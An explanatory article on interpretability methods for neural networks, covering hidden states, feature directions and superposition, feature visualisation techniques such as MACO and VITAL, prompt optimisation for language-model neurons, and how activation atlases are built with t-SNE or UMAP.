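# Feature visualisation, activation atlases and probes: how far they reveal what a neural network's hidden states mean

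## Hidden states, units, directions and features

Feature visualisation, activation atlases and probes are methods for finding out what the numbers inside a neural network stand for. A neural network is a calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs are right on a large set of examples. The calculation runs in stages, called layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and produces a new one. The lists between the input and the output are the network's hidden states, also called activation vectors.

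Nobody chooses what these numbers mean. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Interpretability researchers try to work out those mechanisms afterwards. Their methods produce quite different outputs (a synthetic picture, a map, a yes-or-no prediction, a sentence of English), but they all start from these numbers.

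### One photograph through an image classifier

Much of the work on image networks concerns InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The classification task used 1000 categories, with one correct label per picture.

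A photograph of a dog in a garden enters InceptionV1 as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) lists the sizes of the layers that follow. At the layer researchers call mixed3a, the grid has shrunk to 28 by 28 positions with 256 numbers each. At mixed4c, in the middle of the network, it has 14 by 14 positions with 512 numbers each, and at mixed5b it has 7 by 7 with 1024 numbers each. The network averages the 49 lists of numbers at mixed5b into one, computes 1000 scores from it (the logits, one per category), and converts the scores into probabilities.

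Each position on a grid corresponds to a patch of the photograph. The patches overlap and get larger in later layers. A hidden state in this network is the list of numbers at one position in one layer, such as the 512 numbers at mixed4c over the dog's ear. Mixed4c has 196 such lists for this photograph.

One entry in the list is a unit, or neuron. Its value is a weighted sum of values from the layer before, except that a negative sum becomes zero. The network applies the same weights at every position, so unit 55 over the ear and unit 55 over the lawn are the same detector at two places. For image networks, "unit" usually means the whole channel, which is one detector across all positions. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) calls the resulting values "just vectors of unitless numbers". A value of 7.2 is high or low only by comparison with the same unit's values on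 other pictures.

### One sentence through a language model

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A fairly small example is gpt-oss-20b, which has 20.9 billion weights according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). That is around three thousand times as many as InceptionV1 has.

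The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 201,088. Suppose "The dog chased the" makes four tokens. Each token starts as a list of 2880 numbers, its embedding. The lists then pass through 24 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP block, which works on each token separately. Each block computes 2880 new numbers for each token and adds them to the corresponding numbers in that token's list.

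*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. If each list had three numbers instead of 2880, an embedding of (1, 0, 2), an attention output of (0, 2, −1) and an MLP output of (1, 0, 0) would add up to (2, 2, 1). The stream at any token after any layer is a hidden state, so the four tokens have 96 hidden states across 24 layers. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's list into 201,088 scores, one for each possible next token.

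That last list belongs to the word "the", but for the model to give "cat" a high score, the list must also contain some information about dogs and chasing, which attention moves to that position. This makes hidden states in language models harder to interpret than those in image classifiers, because the token at a residual stream's position may tell us very little about its contents, whereas the patch of photograph under a grid position gives at least a clue.

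### Units, directions and features

Suppose a layer of an image network has three units, and their values are (2, 2, 0) for a patch of dog's coat, (2, 0, 2) for a car bonnet and (0, 1, 1) for a lawn. Unit 1 has the value 2 for both the coat and the bonnet, so it does not separate them. Unit 2 does, with 2 for the coat and 0 for the bonnet, but it also responds to the lawn, with a value of 1.

A direction is a weighted combination of units. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, define it as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer. To find out how strongly a hidden state points along a direction, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products, which gives their dot product. For the direction (1, 1, −1):

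- coat: 2 + 2 − 0 = 4
- bonnet: 2 + 0 − 2 = 0
- lawn: 0 + 1 − 1 = 0

The direction separates the coat cleanly, which no single unit does. A unit is itself a direction, since the dot product with (1, 0, 0) is the value of unit 1. Dot products grow with the size of the numbers, so a coat patch at (4, 4, 0) would score 8. When only the angle matters, researchers divide the dot product by the lengths of both vectors to get the cosine similarity, which is 0.82 for either coat patch.

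Finally, the feature is fur, which is a property of the photograph, not of the list of numbers. "This layer represents fur along (1, 1, −1)" is a hypothesis that connects the two. Three patches are far too few to establish it, because the direction might equally track brownness, or anything soft.

The literature uses the word "feature" less consistently than this. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things called features, including directions, entries in a learned dictionary and parts of a circuit, and attributes the ambiguity to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis. It is also unclear which properties should count as features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. "Any function of the input" is too broad, because it would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat".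 "Any property that people understand" excludes anything a network has found that people haven't. They settle loosely on properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admit that this is slightly circular.

The search for directions rests on an assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. In its usual form a hidden state h is roughly a sum,

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

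where each w is the direction for one feature and each f is the strength of that feature in the input. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, on which every feature has a direction, from a weak one, on which some do. The strong version looks false. In the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle. The weak version has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, which is why Lee and colleagues doubt that it deserves the name of hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and that seems about right.

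Whether single units are worth studying depends on the kind of layer. InceptionV1 turns negative sums into zeros in each unit separately, which gives some reason to expect features to line up with units. A language model's residual stream has no such step. Elhage and colleagues note in the 2021 framework paper that if one rotated the whole stream, and rotated the weights that connect to it to match, the model would behave identically even though every entry in every list had changed. So there is no particular reason to expect entry 1,407 of a residual stream to mean anything, and researchers who work on language models mostly study directions.

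### Why one unit can respond to unrelated things

Even where units have a special status, many of them respond to unrelated things, and researchers call these units polysemantic. Unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues say the unit isn't detecting some subtle property that these share, because images optimised to excite it contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Polysemantic units make a computation hard to trace, because when a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, there are 25 possible connections to sort out.

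One possible reason is that the features run at an angle to the units. In a layer of two units, fur might lie along (0.71, 0.71) and car metal along (0.71, −0.71). Unit 1 then has the same value for fur as for metal, so it looks polysemantic. But the two directions are at right angles, so a dot product with each recovers its feature without error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a 45° rotation of this kind to show that polysemantic units are not, by themselves, evidence that a layer has too few dimensions for its features.

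A layer may also hold more features than it has units, which is called superposition. A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature must overlap with the others. Shi and colleagues work through the case of three directions in a plane, 120° apart, where the dot product of any two is −½. Suppose only feature 1 is present, at strength 2. The dot products of the hidden state with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Setting the negative values to zero gives a readout of 2, 0, 0, which is exactly the strength of each of the three features, although the hidden state has only two numbers.

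The readout is wrong when features occur together. With features 1 and 2 both at strength 2, it is 1, 1, 0, half of what it should be. With all three at equal strength, the directions cancel and the hidden state is (0, 0), the same as for a patch with none of the features. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Many real properties are sparse. For example, most photographs contain no dog, and most sentences do not mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

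Elhage and colleagues observed this in their toy models, very small networks that had to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features occurred often, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers can fit far more features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of units.

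Whether large trained networks do the same is a separate question, which the toy-model paper treats cautiously. The experimenter chooses a toy model's features and can inspect their directions, but the features of a real network are usually unknown, as Shi and colleagues stress, so researchers have to estimate them from the hidden states.

### Four questions about a hidden state

"What does this hidden state mean?" is too vague to test. It breaks up into four narrower questions, and different tools go with each.

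| Question | What researchers do | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| What input drives it most? | Search for the image or text that gives a unit or direction a very high value | Feature visualisation, top-scoring examples from a dataset |
| Which inputs produce similar states? | Collect many hidden states and place similar ones side by side | Activation atlases |
| What can be decoded from it? | Predict a property, a word or a description from the numbers | Probes, lenses, verbalisers |
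| What does it do to the output? | Estimate or measure how the output shifts when the state changes | Attribution, interventions |

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property of the input from a hidden state. A lens converts the state into scores over a language model's vocabulary, and a verbaliser is a second language model that describes the state in sentences. These categories overlap. For example, an activation atlas illustrates its regions with optimised images and labels them by attribution. Sparse autoencoders rebuild a hidden state from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of directions. They are mostly used at an earlier stage, to supply directions about which one can then ask all four questions.

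The tools also differ in where they start. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish work that takes a component of the network and looks for its role from work that takes a concept and looks for a component to match. Feature visualisation starts with a component, and its weakness is that somebody has to interpret the picture. Probes start with a concept, so they can find only what somebody thought to look for.

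A unit can carry information that the rest of the network doesn't use. In the three-patch example, if the rest of the network computes only a single score, twice unit 1 plus unit 2, the car bonnet, at (2, 0, 2), scores 4. Unit 3 is a decent sign of a car (2, against 0 for the coat and 1 for the lawn), so a probe could decode "car" from it, but setting unit 3 to zero leaves the score at 4. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, accordingly treat tools that only observe hidden states as sources of hypotheses, and interventions as the way to test them.

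All of this is difficult because no dataset gives the correct meaning of the 512 numbers over the dog's ear, as ImageNet gives the correct label for every photograph. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced a verbaliser, acknowledges that "we don't know what thoughts an activation actually encodes", and that nobody can therefore check an explanation directly. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) gets round this problem by using sequences from hidden Markov models, simple random processes whose internal states the experimenter knows exactly, though success there does not guarantee success on ordinary English.

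The other way is to state how strong a claim a given result supports. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. The weakest is that some decoder predicts the feature better than it could without the hidden state. A much stronger claim is that changing the feature changes the network's behaviour through the proposed route. The strongest is that an account of the feature correctly predicts the network's internal activity and output in cases that weren't used to build the account.

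## Making an input that activates a chosen unit

Researchers can find out what activates a unit most strongly by building an input from scratch. They start with an image of random noise, work out how each pixel should change to raise the unit's activation, change all the pixels slightly, and repeat this a few thousand times. This procedure is called activation maximisation, and the resulting image is called a feature visualisation.

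The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and the image x is the unknown:

x* = argmax f(x)

Here f(x) is the unit's activation and x* is the image that makes it largest. The gradient ∇f(x) is a list with one slope per pixel value, which gives how fast the activation rises as that value rises. Each step of gradient ascent moves the image a short way along the gradient, with η as the step size:

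x ← x + η∇f(x)

The choice of f determines what the picture shows. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* gives the formula for a neuron at one grid position, and for a whole channel, where f is the sum over all positions. For a direction, f is the dot product with the hidden state. For a category such as "tiger", f is usually the logit. The probability makes a poorer target because it can rise simply by the other categories' scores falling, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) explain in *Feature Visualization*. (Feature inversion uses the same machinery, but its target is a complete activation vector.)

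Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea of optimising an input to activate a chosen unit in 2009, and Karen Simonyan and colleagues applied it to convolutional image classifiers in 2013. In 2015, Google's DeepDream started from a photograph and maximised the squared activations of an entire layer, which turned patterns the layer had faintly detected in the photograph into dream-like scenery. *Feature Visualization* later combined earlier techniques and produced a picture for every channel of InceptionV1.

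### Two small cases

A unit with two inputs and weights (3, 4) computes f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Its gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so gradient ascent would increase the activation without limit. To prevent this, we rescale the input to length 1 after each step. From (1, 0), where the activation is 3, adding 0.1 times the gradient gives (1.3, 0.4), which rescales to (0.96, 0.29) and has an activation of 4.04. The next step raises the activation to 4.56. The search converges on (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 5, the maximum for an input of length 1. This input is the weights divided by their length, so for a linear unit the visualisation is a picture of the weights.

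A unit could also compute the larger of two responses, f(x) = max(x₁, x₂), where x₁ measures how cat-like the input is and x₂ how car-like. If the search starts at (0.8, 0.6), only x₁ affects the result, so the gradient is (1, 0) and the search ends at (1, 0), a purely cat-like input. If it starts at (0.6, 0.8), it ends at (0, 1), a purely car-like input. Both inputs reach the maximum activation of 1, but each search finds only one of the two things the unit detects.

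Running the search many times does not necessarily reveal everything a unit responds to. If a unit responds to cats and slightly less to cars, as in max(x₁, 0.9x₂), a researcher who runs the search a hundred times and keeps only the image with the highest activation will always keep an image of a cat.

### Why the plain method produces noise

On a real network, the plain update produces fine, meaningless speckle that activates the unit very strongly. This is partly because the input is so large. InceptionV1 takes in about 150,000 numbers. If a unit were linear and every weight were 0.01 or −0.01, changing each number by 0.01, up or down to match the sign of its weight, would raise the activation by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15. The change would be too small to see and would not form a recognisable pattern.

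The architecture makes the speckle worse. Many layers slide a small window over the grid, skipping positions. If the window is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, it covers pixels 1–3, then 3–5, then 5–7. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall in two windows, while pixels 4 and 6 fall in one, so the gradient has a built-in checkerboard pattern. *Feature Visualization* describes this as an important part of the cause, but says the speckle is not fully understood. The speckle is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny deliberate changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer.

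The search therefore needs some restriction. The simplest is to subtract a penalty and maximise f(x) − λR(x), where R is large for unnatural images and λ sets the penalty's weight. R can, for example, be the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. This removes speckle, but it also discourages sharp edges, which many units detect. All restrictions have a drawback of this kind, because they add information that did not come from the network.

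### What each remedy adds

Transformation robustness means shifting, rotating or resizing the image at random before each step, so that the search maximises the average of f over many slightly different versions. Suppose a unit has weights (1, −1, 1, −1) on four neighbouring pixels. The stripe (1, −1, 1, −1) gives an activation of 4, but the same stripe shifted by one pixel gives −4, so the average of the two is 0. Shifting a larger shape by one pixel changes the activation much less. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%, over 2560 steps. The method assumes that such changes don't matter to the unit, so it produces the wrong picture for a unit that depends on exact alignment.

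The Fourier parameterisation treats an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that make up light and dark regions to fine ones that make up texture. Instead of pixel values, the search adjusts a number z for each wave. The wave's strength in the image is x = wz, where w is larger for broad waves. A plain gradient step then changes x by w² times as much as it would if the search adjusted x directly. If w is 10 for a broad wave and 1 for a fine one, the broad wave's strength changes a hundred times as much for the same slope, so large structure appears before speckle can build up.

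This changes which of the many local maxima the search reaches, although in principle the best image stays the same. The picture's smoothness and palette come partly from photographs, because the values of w are based on the balance of broad and fine waves in natural images, and a similar correction for colour uses correlations measured on the training set.

A diversity term deals with the cat-and-car problem. The search optimises several images at once and subtracts a penalty, weighted by λ, for similarity between them. For the unit max(x₁, 0.9x₂), two cats have a total activation of 2 and a cosine similarity of 1, so they score 2 − λ. A cat and a car score 1.9 with no penalty, which is higher when λ exceeds 0.1. For real images, *Feature Visualization* measures similarity by which channels are active together across the picture, a measure borrowed from work on artistic style.

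Adding a diversity term, which pushes the optimised images to differ from one another, can considerably change what a unit appears to detect. For unit 143 of layer mixed4a in InceptionV1, a single optimised image has eyes and downward curves and looks like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some of the images have no eyes and one has upward curves, which suggests that the unit mostly detects fur. Real photographs that activate the unit broadly confirm this, and they include a spoon whose texture and colour resemble fur. But the diversity term can also create irrelevant details, and *Feature Visualization* gives stray eyes as one example.

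Learned priors are the strongest remedy. A generator, a second network trained to produce realistic pictures, turns a short list of numbers into an image. The search adjusts only that list, so every candidate looks like a photograph. But if the unit detects only fur, the generator may well add the rest of the dog, and the picture doesn't show which parts the unit responds to. More recent versions steer an image generator with a written prompt, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that reducing an image to a prompt also loses information. A weaker prior seems preferable for learning about a network, even if its pictures are slightly ugly.

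### Deeper networks and MACO

The 2017 recipe worked well on InceptionV1 and networks of similar age. It failed on later ones, including vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that deeper networks need more and stronger transformations, and that no number of them is enough for modern architectures.

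To find the reason, they used the 2017 method to make ten images for each of the 1000 ImageNet categories on a vision transformer, and compared the average strength of each wave in these images with its average in real photographs. The optimised images had far more energy in the fine waves. Images made on the older networks LeNet and VGG did not show this excess. They think that favouring broad waves is not enough when a network is deep enough, because the fine waves eventually appear in the image anyway.

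Their method, MACO, removes the possibility altogether. Each wave has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which sets where its peaks fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and lets the search change only the phases:

φ* = argmax E[ f(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)))) ]

where F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels, τ is a random transformation and E is the average over transformations. Two transformations are enough, random crops and added noise. The justification is that people recognise objects mainly by phase, so fixing the magnitudes should cost little.

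To compare the methods, Fel and colleagues made images for 500 categories and gave them to six other classifiers. Those classifiers recognised 48–84% of the MACO images made from a vision transformer, compared with 25–62% for the 2017 method. This is decent evidence that the images contain features of the category and not just quirks of one network, although networks trained on the same photographs may share some quirks.

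MACO also gives up some activation to make its images more realistic. When Fel and colleagues removed the crops, the noise and a mask that fades out unimportant areas, the target logit on one transformer rose from 5.12 to 11.7, but the images looked less like real photographs. MACO also cannot produce some images because it fixes the magnitude of each wave. A picture filled with regular stripes, for example, has nearly all its energy in a few waves, so MACO cannot produce one even for a unit that responds only to such stripes.

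### VITAL and the distribution of real activations

MACO's images still tend to repeat features, such as a dozen overlapping beaks, because the objective is to maximise activation, and if one beak activates a channel, more beaks activate it more. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces this objective with a search for an image whose activations have the same distribution as those of about 50 reference images. The references are random photographs from a category when the target is that category, and the image patches that activate a unit most when the target is a unit inside the network.

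The comparison uses a sort-matching loss. For one channel, let z be the list of its values at all D positions in the generated image. Sort the values for each reference image from smallest to largest, and average these sorted lists. Then give the smallest average to the position where z is smallest, the next smallest to the next, and so on. This produces a target list zʳ, and the loss is

L = (1/D) Σ (zᵢ − zᵢʳ)²

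which VITAL adds up over channels and several layers, together with small penalties for noise.

Suppose a beak channel has four positions, and two reference photographs give the sorted values (0, 0, 1, 9) and (0, 2, 3, 7). Their average is (0, 1, 2, 8), which is one strong response and three weak ones. A generated image with beaks everywhere has z = (9, 6, 8, 7), so its target, matched by rank, is (8, 0, 2, 1) and the loss is (1 + 36 + 36 + 36)/4 = 27.25. Gradient descent on this loss lowers the first response slightly and the other three much more. The loss doesn't depend on where the beaks were in the references, so the generated image can have its beak anywhere.

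Matching every activation in the reference images would also copy their backgrounds. Photographs of animals often contain grass, so channels that respond to grass would be active whether or not grass affects the chosen unit. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance before matching. It computes relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that works backwards from the chosen unit, dividing its activation among the earlier values that contributed to it. VITAL uses this weighting mainly for units inside the network. For whole categories, the weighting can remove too much of the picture for human viewers. For the mushroom category "agaric", the relevance-weighted picture kept little beyond the cap.

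ResNet50, a widely used classifier, assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the intended category, compared with 29.4% of MACO's. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, correctly classified 66.6% of VITAL's images and 12.9% of MACO's, compared with 69.1% of real photographs. Human raters also preferred VITAL's images.

But VITAL starts with reference photographs of the right category, so its images can be expected to resemble that category. Görgün and colleagues tested this dependence by adding images from other categories to the references. With 20 added, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, while ResNet50 still assigned the intended category 99.9% of the time. When the references were chosen at random, the generated images lost coherence. The references therefore supply much of what people see in a VITAL image, and the image is better evidence about how the network processes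 those photographs than about what would activate the unit most strongly.

Across 90 units inside ResNet50, VITAL's images activated the chosen unit slightly more than the 50 real images that activate it most did on average. MACO's images activated it less, even though MACO, unlike VITAL, is designed to maximise activation. VITAL can also show the different meanings of a single unit by grouping the image patches that activate it most and making one picture per group. For channel 485, which responds to burritos and to dogs' bodies, this gave separate pictures of each.

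### Maximal inputs and typical inputs

A successful search finds the input with the highest activation, which may be nothing like the inputs that normally activate the unit. In the (3, 4) example, suppose real inputs are always either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The highest activation from a real input is then 4. The optimised input, (0.6, 0.8), reaches 5, but it is a mixture of the two that never occurs.

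In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied feature visualisation to TRIBE v2, a model that uses the hidden states of a video network to predict activity across the human brain's surface, as a scanner would measure it. They optimised still images to raise the predicted activity of one region while keeping the average over the rest of the brain low, with five runs of 3000 steps for each region. Neuroscientists already know roughly what several of the brain's visual regions respond to, so the images can be checked against that knowledge.

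For the fusiform face area, which responds to faces, all five runs produced facial features such as eyes, nose ridges and jaw outlines. The best run reached a predicted activation of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face, 0.039 for a line drawing and −0.020 for random noise. The optimised image therefore produced about four times the photograph's predicted activation without being a better picture of a face. The comparison uses only one photograph, and a search through thousands might well have found a stronger one. The activations are also only the model's predictions, since nobody showed these images to a person in a scanner.

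Two details support the distinction between maximal and typical. The method's clearest face did not produce the highest activation. When Bladon and Bent allowed colour, the activation stayed about the same (0.343), but part of it now came from fine adversarial texture over the face. High activation does not guarantee specificity either, since the image optimised for visual area V3 activated the neighbouring area V4 more strongly than V3.

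An alternative to optimisation is to run a large dataset through the network and look at the real inputs with the highest activations. These top-activating examples contain no speckle and need no prior, and the same search also finds examples at middling activations, where a unit may behave quite differently. Their main weakness is that things occur together in real photographs. If the top images for a channel all show a dog with a tennis ball, *Learned Features* notes, they do not reveal whether the channel detects the dog, the ball or both. An optimised image can separate the two, because a ball should appear in it only if the ball raises the activation or a learned prior adds one. It is sensible to use both methods, as with the fur unit, where optimisation suggested a hypothesis that was then checked against photographs.

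### Why text is harder to optimise

Gradient ascent is harder to use on text than on images because tokens, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts. It can find an embedding that activates the chosen unit, but in general no token has that embedding, and replacing it with the nearest real one can lose most of the activation. Trying every possible prompt is infeasible, since with the 201,088-token vocabulary of gpt-oss-20b there are about 4 × 10⁶³ prompts of 12 tokens.

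Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method originally designed for attacking chatbots. It uses the gradient only to shortlist promising replacement tokens at each position. It then makes prompts that each differ from the current one by a single shortlisted token, runs the model on all of them, and keeps the best. On its own, this search produces gibberish, the textual counterpart of speckle in images. Thompson and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for improbable text from the activation, equal to λ times the average surprisal a language model assigns to each successive token. They run the search for eight values of λ at once, which produces prompts ranging from fluent ones with modest activations to strange ones with high activations.

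One experiment optimised prompts to activate neurons in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion weights. A neuron in layer 10 responded to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and misspellings such as "exmaple". It responded most strongly to odd combinations, such as "so for example" at the end of a garbled sentence. The optimised prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the best equally fluent passages in 500 million tokens of real text. However, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs, so a single run could easily have missed the pattern. Below an activation of about 5, the neuron responded to many unrelated things, which a search for the maximum would not show.

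Changing one token at a time can miss better prompts, because reaching them may require several changes that are useless separately. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to rewrite parts of the prompt at intervals. Their best version kept the tokens with the highest activations and used the second model to fill in text around many of them. On 205 directions from sparse autoencoders, and counting only reasonably fluent text, it beat the top-activating real examples about 97% of the time. Some results corrected existing labels. For example, the top examples for one direction suggested recent celebrities, but optimised prompts with famous people from the past activated it more.

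Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, question whether fluency is worth pursuing. They found that the gradient is a poor guide for ranking tokens in the shortlist. Tokens near the top were hardly more likely to improve the prompt than tokens lower down, though they accounted for more of the large improvements. Their own method grows several families of prompts from different starting points and prevents any one family from taking over. In tests on 486 directions in the model Gemma 2 2B, it reached a higher activation than Greedy Coordinate Gradient on 70% of the directions and a higher activation than the method of Thompson and colleagues on 79%.

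Three raters, one of them an author, then judged how clearly the prompts for 60 of these directions showed the intended pattern. A fluency penalty made no real difference to clarity, but prompts with higher activations were generally clearer. This does not quite contradict the earlier work, because sparse autoencoders aim for directions with a single meaning, and even a garbled prompt may contain the one word that reveals it. Garbled text could be much harder to interpret for a neuron with several meanings.

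Even a fairly large collection of real text may lack the input that best fits an arbitrary direction. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) presents a system that receives a direction and writes text to activate it. The paper compares this system with a search through 10 million tokens of ordinary text for the closest matches to 400 directions, which were hidden states from layer 42 of the language model Qwen3.6-27B. The search reached a cosine similarity of only 0.60, even though each direction came from a real passage whose own hidden state would match it perfectly.

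## How an activation atlas is built

Activation maximisation makes a picture of one unit or direction at a time, and somebody has to choose which. Making a picture for each of the 512 units at mixed4c is easy, but a patch of dog's coat activates many units at once, and pictures of separate units don't show which combinations occur. Shan Carter and colleagues, who introduced activation atlases in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, compare units to letters and combinations of units to words. Although the 26 letters can spell any English word, we learn far more about English from a list of common words than from the alphabet.

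The units in a layer can be active in too many combinations to visualise them all. If each unit could only be on or off, a layer of 512 units would have about 10¹⁵⁴ possible states. Real photographs produce a tiny fraction of these, so we can collect hidden states from photographs and make pictures of those. But a picture of a single hidden state covers only one patch of one photograph. An activation atlas groups a very large number of hidden states by similarity, averages each group, and shows a picture of each average on a map.

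### Inverting one hidden state

The pictures come from feature inversion, which Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, first applied to modern image classifiers. They start from noise and look for an image whose hidden state matches a given one:

x* = argmin ‖h(x) − h₀‖² + λR(x)

Here h(x) is the hidden state for image x, h₀ is the target, and R is a penalty for unnatural images, as in activation maximisation.

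Many images can share a hidden state. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, h = x₁ + x₂, and the original image is (1, 5), so the target is 6. The images (6, 0), (0, 6) and (3, 3) also give 6. If the penalty R is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ is very small, the search ends at about (3, 3) instead of the original. Inversion shows one of the images that share the hidden state, and the penalty determines which one.

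Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of a close copy of AlexNet, an early image classifier, for 100 photographs. Inverting the first few layers recovered almost the whole photograph, and inverting later ones produced a blurrier but still faithful version. The last layers produced parts of the original in new arrangements, such as several copies of a flamingo in different places. Yet the hidden states still matched well, with an average error at the final layer of 8.5% of the typical distance between the hidden states of two different photographs. With a penalty a hundred times weaker, the error fell to 5.3%, but the images barely looked natural. A picture can therefore match a hidden state closely without resembling anything the network normally receives.

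Another approach is to train a second network to rebuild photographs from their hidden states. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) recovered colours and rough outlines this way, even from the final class probabilities. As with any learned prior, the drawback is that the second network can fill in what photographs usually contain.

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) made a picture of the hidden state at every grid position in a photograph. At layer mixed4d, this gives 196 small pictures, arranged in the same layout as the patches they come from. *Activation Grids*, a code notebook that accompanies the article, points out that searching separately for the pictures of similar hidden states can give inconsistent results, with some dog snouts facing left and others right. The notebook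 addresses this by letting similar hidden states share part of their image during the search.

These grids still describe one photograph. *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes* (Karpathy, 2014) maps 50,000 ImageNet photographs, placing them near each other if a classifier gave them similar lists of 4096 numbers. The map shows the photographs themselves, so a viewer can see that the network treats two of them as similar but has to guess which shared property is responsible. An atlas is laid out in the same way but shows inverted hidden states instead of photographs.

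### From a million photographs to a map

Carter and colleagues ran a million randomly chosen ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1. From each photograph they kept the hidden state at one random grid position, avoiding the edges, where the border of the picture distorts the values. Sampling one position per photograph presumably gives more variety than sampling many overlapping patches of the same scene. They later found that 100,000 hidden states were often enough.

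For mixed4c, the result is a million hidden states, each a list of 512 numbers. A dimensionality reduction algorithm, either UMAP or t-SNE, gives each hidden state a position on a flat map. Carter and colleagues then draw a grid over the map and average the hidden states in each cell, unit by unit. If a cell contains (4, 2, 0) and (4, 0, 2), the average is (4, 1, 1), which keeps what the two have in common and weakens the rest. Finally, they make a picture for each average.

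*Simple Activation Atlas*, the reference code, sorts 100,000 hidden states into a grid of 20 by 20 cells, an average of 250 per cell. It leaves a cell blank if it contains ten or fewer. The interactive atlas on the website of Distill, which published the article, offers grids of up to 320 by 320. At that size, a million hidden states would average about ten per cell. The choice of grid size is somewhat arbitrary, like the width of the bars in a histogram, but averaging over cells that are too large can hide important features.

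Before settling on a grid, Carter and colleagues tried several clustering algorithms, including k-means, which look for natural groups among the original 512-number lists. They judged the resulting pictures worse and harder to interpret. A grid also lets a viewer zoom in from large cells to small ones while everything stays in the same place. Carter and colleagues still regard the choice between a grid and clustering as open.

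### What t-SNE and UMAP preserve

No flat map can preserve all the distances between hidden states. A sheet of paper can hold at most three points that are all the same distance from one another, while a 512-dimensional space can hold 513. Distances between high-dimensional points also tend to be similar, which *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) gives as the reason that methods designed to reproduce every distance often fail. t-SNE and UMAP are designed only to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it.

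t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, first converts distances into shares of similarity. *A Comparative Study of UMAP and Other Dimensionality Reduction Methods* (2026) gives the formula for the share that point i assigns to point j:

p(j|i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ/2σᵢ²)

where d is the distance between two hidden states, the sum runs over all points other than i, and σᵢ sets how far point i's neighbourhood extends. Suppose that σ is 1 and point A has only two others to consider, B at distance 1 and C at distance 3. B's share is 0.98 and C's is 0.02. If C moves out to distance 6, its share drops to practically zero, which is hardly a change. The shares record that B is a neighbour and C is not, but almost nothing about how far away C is.

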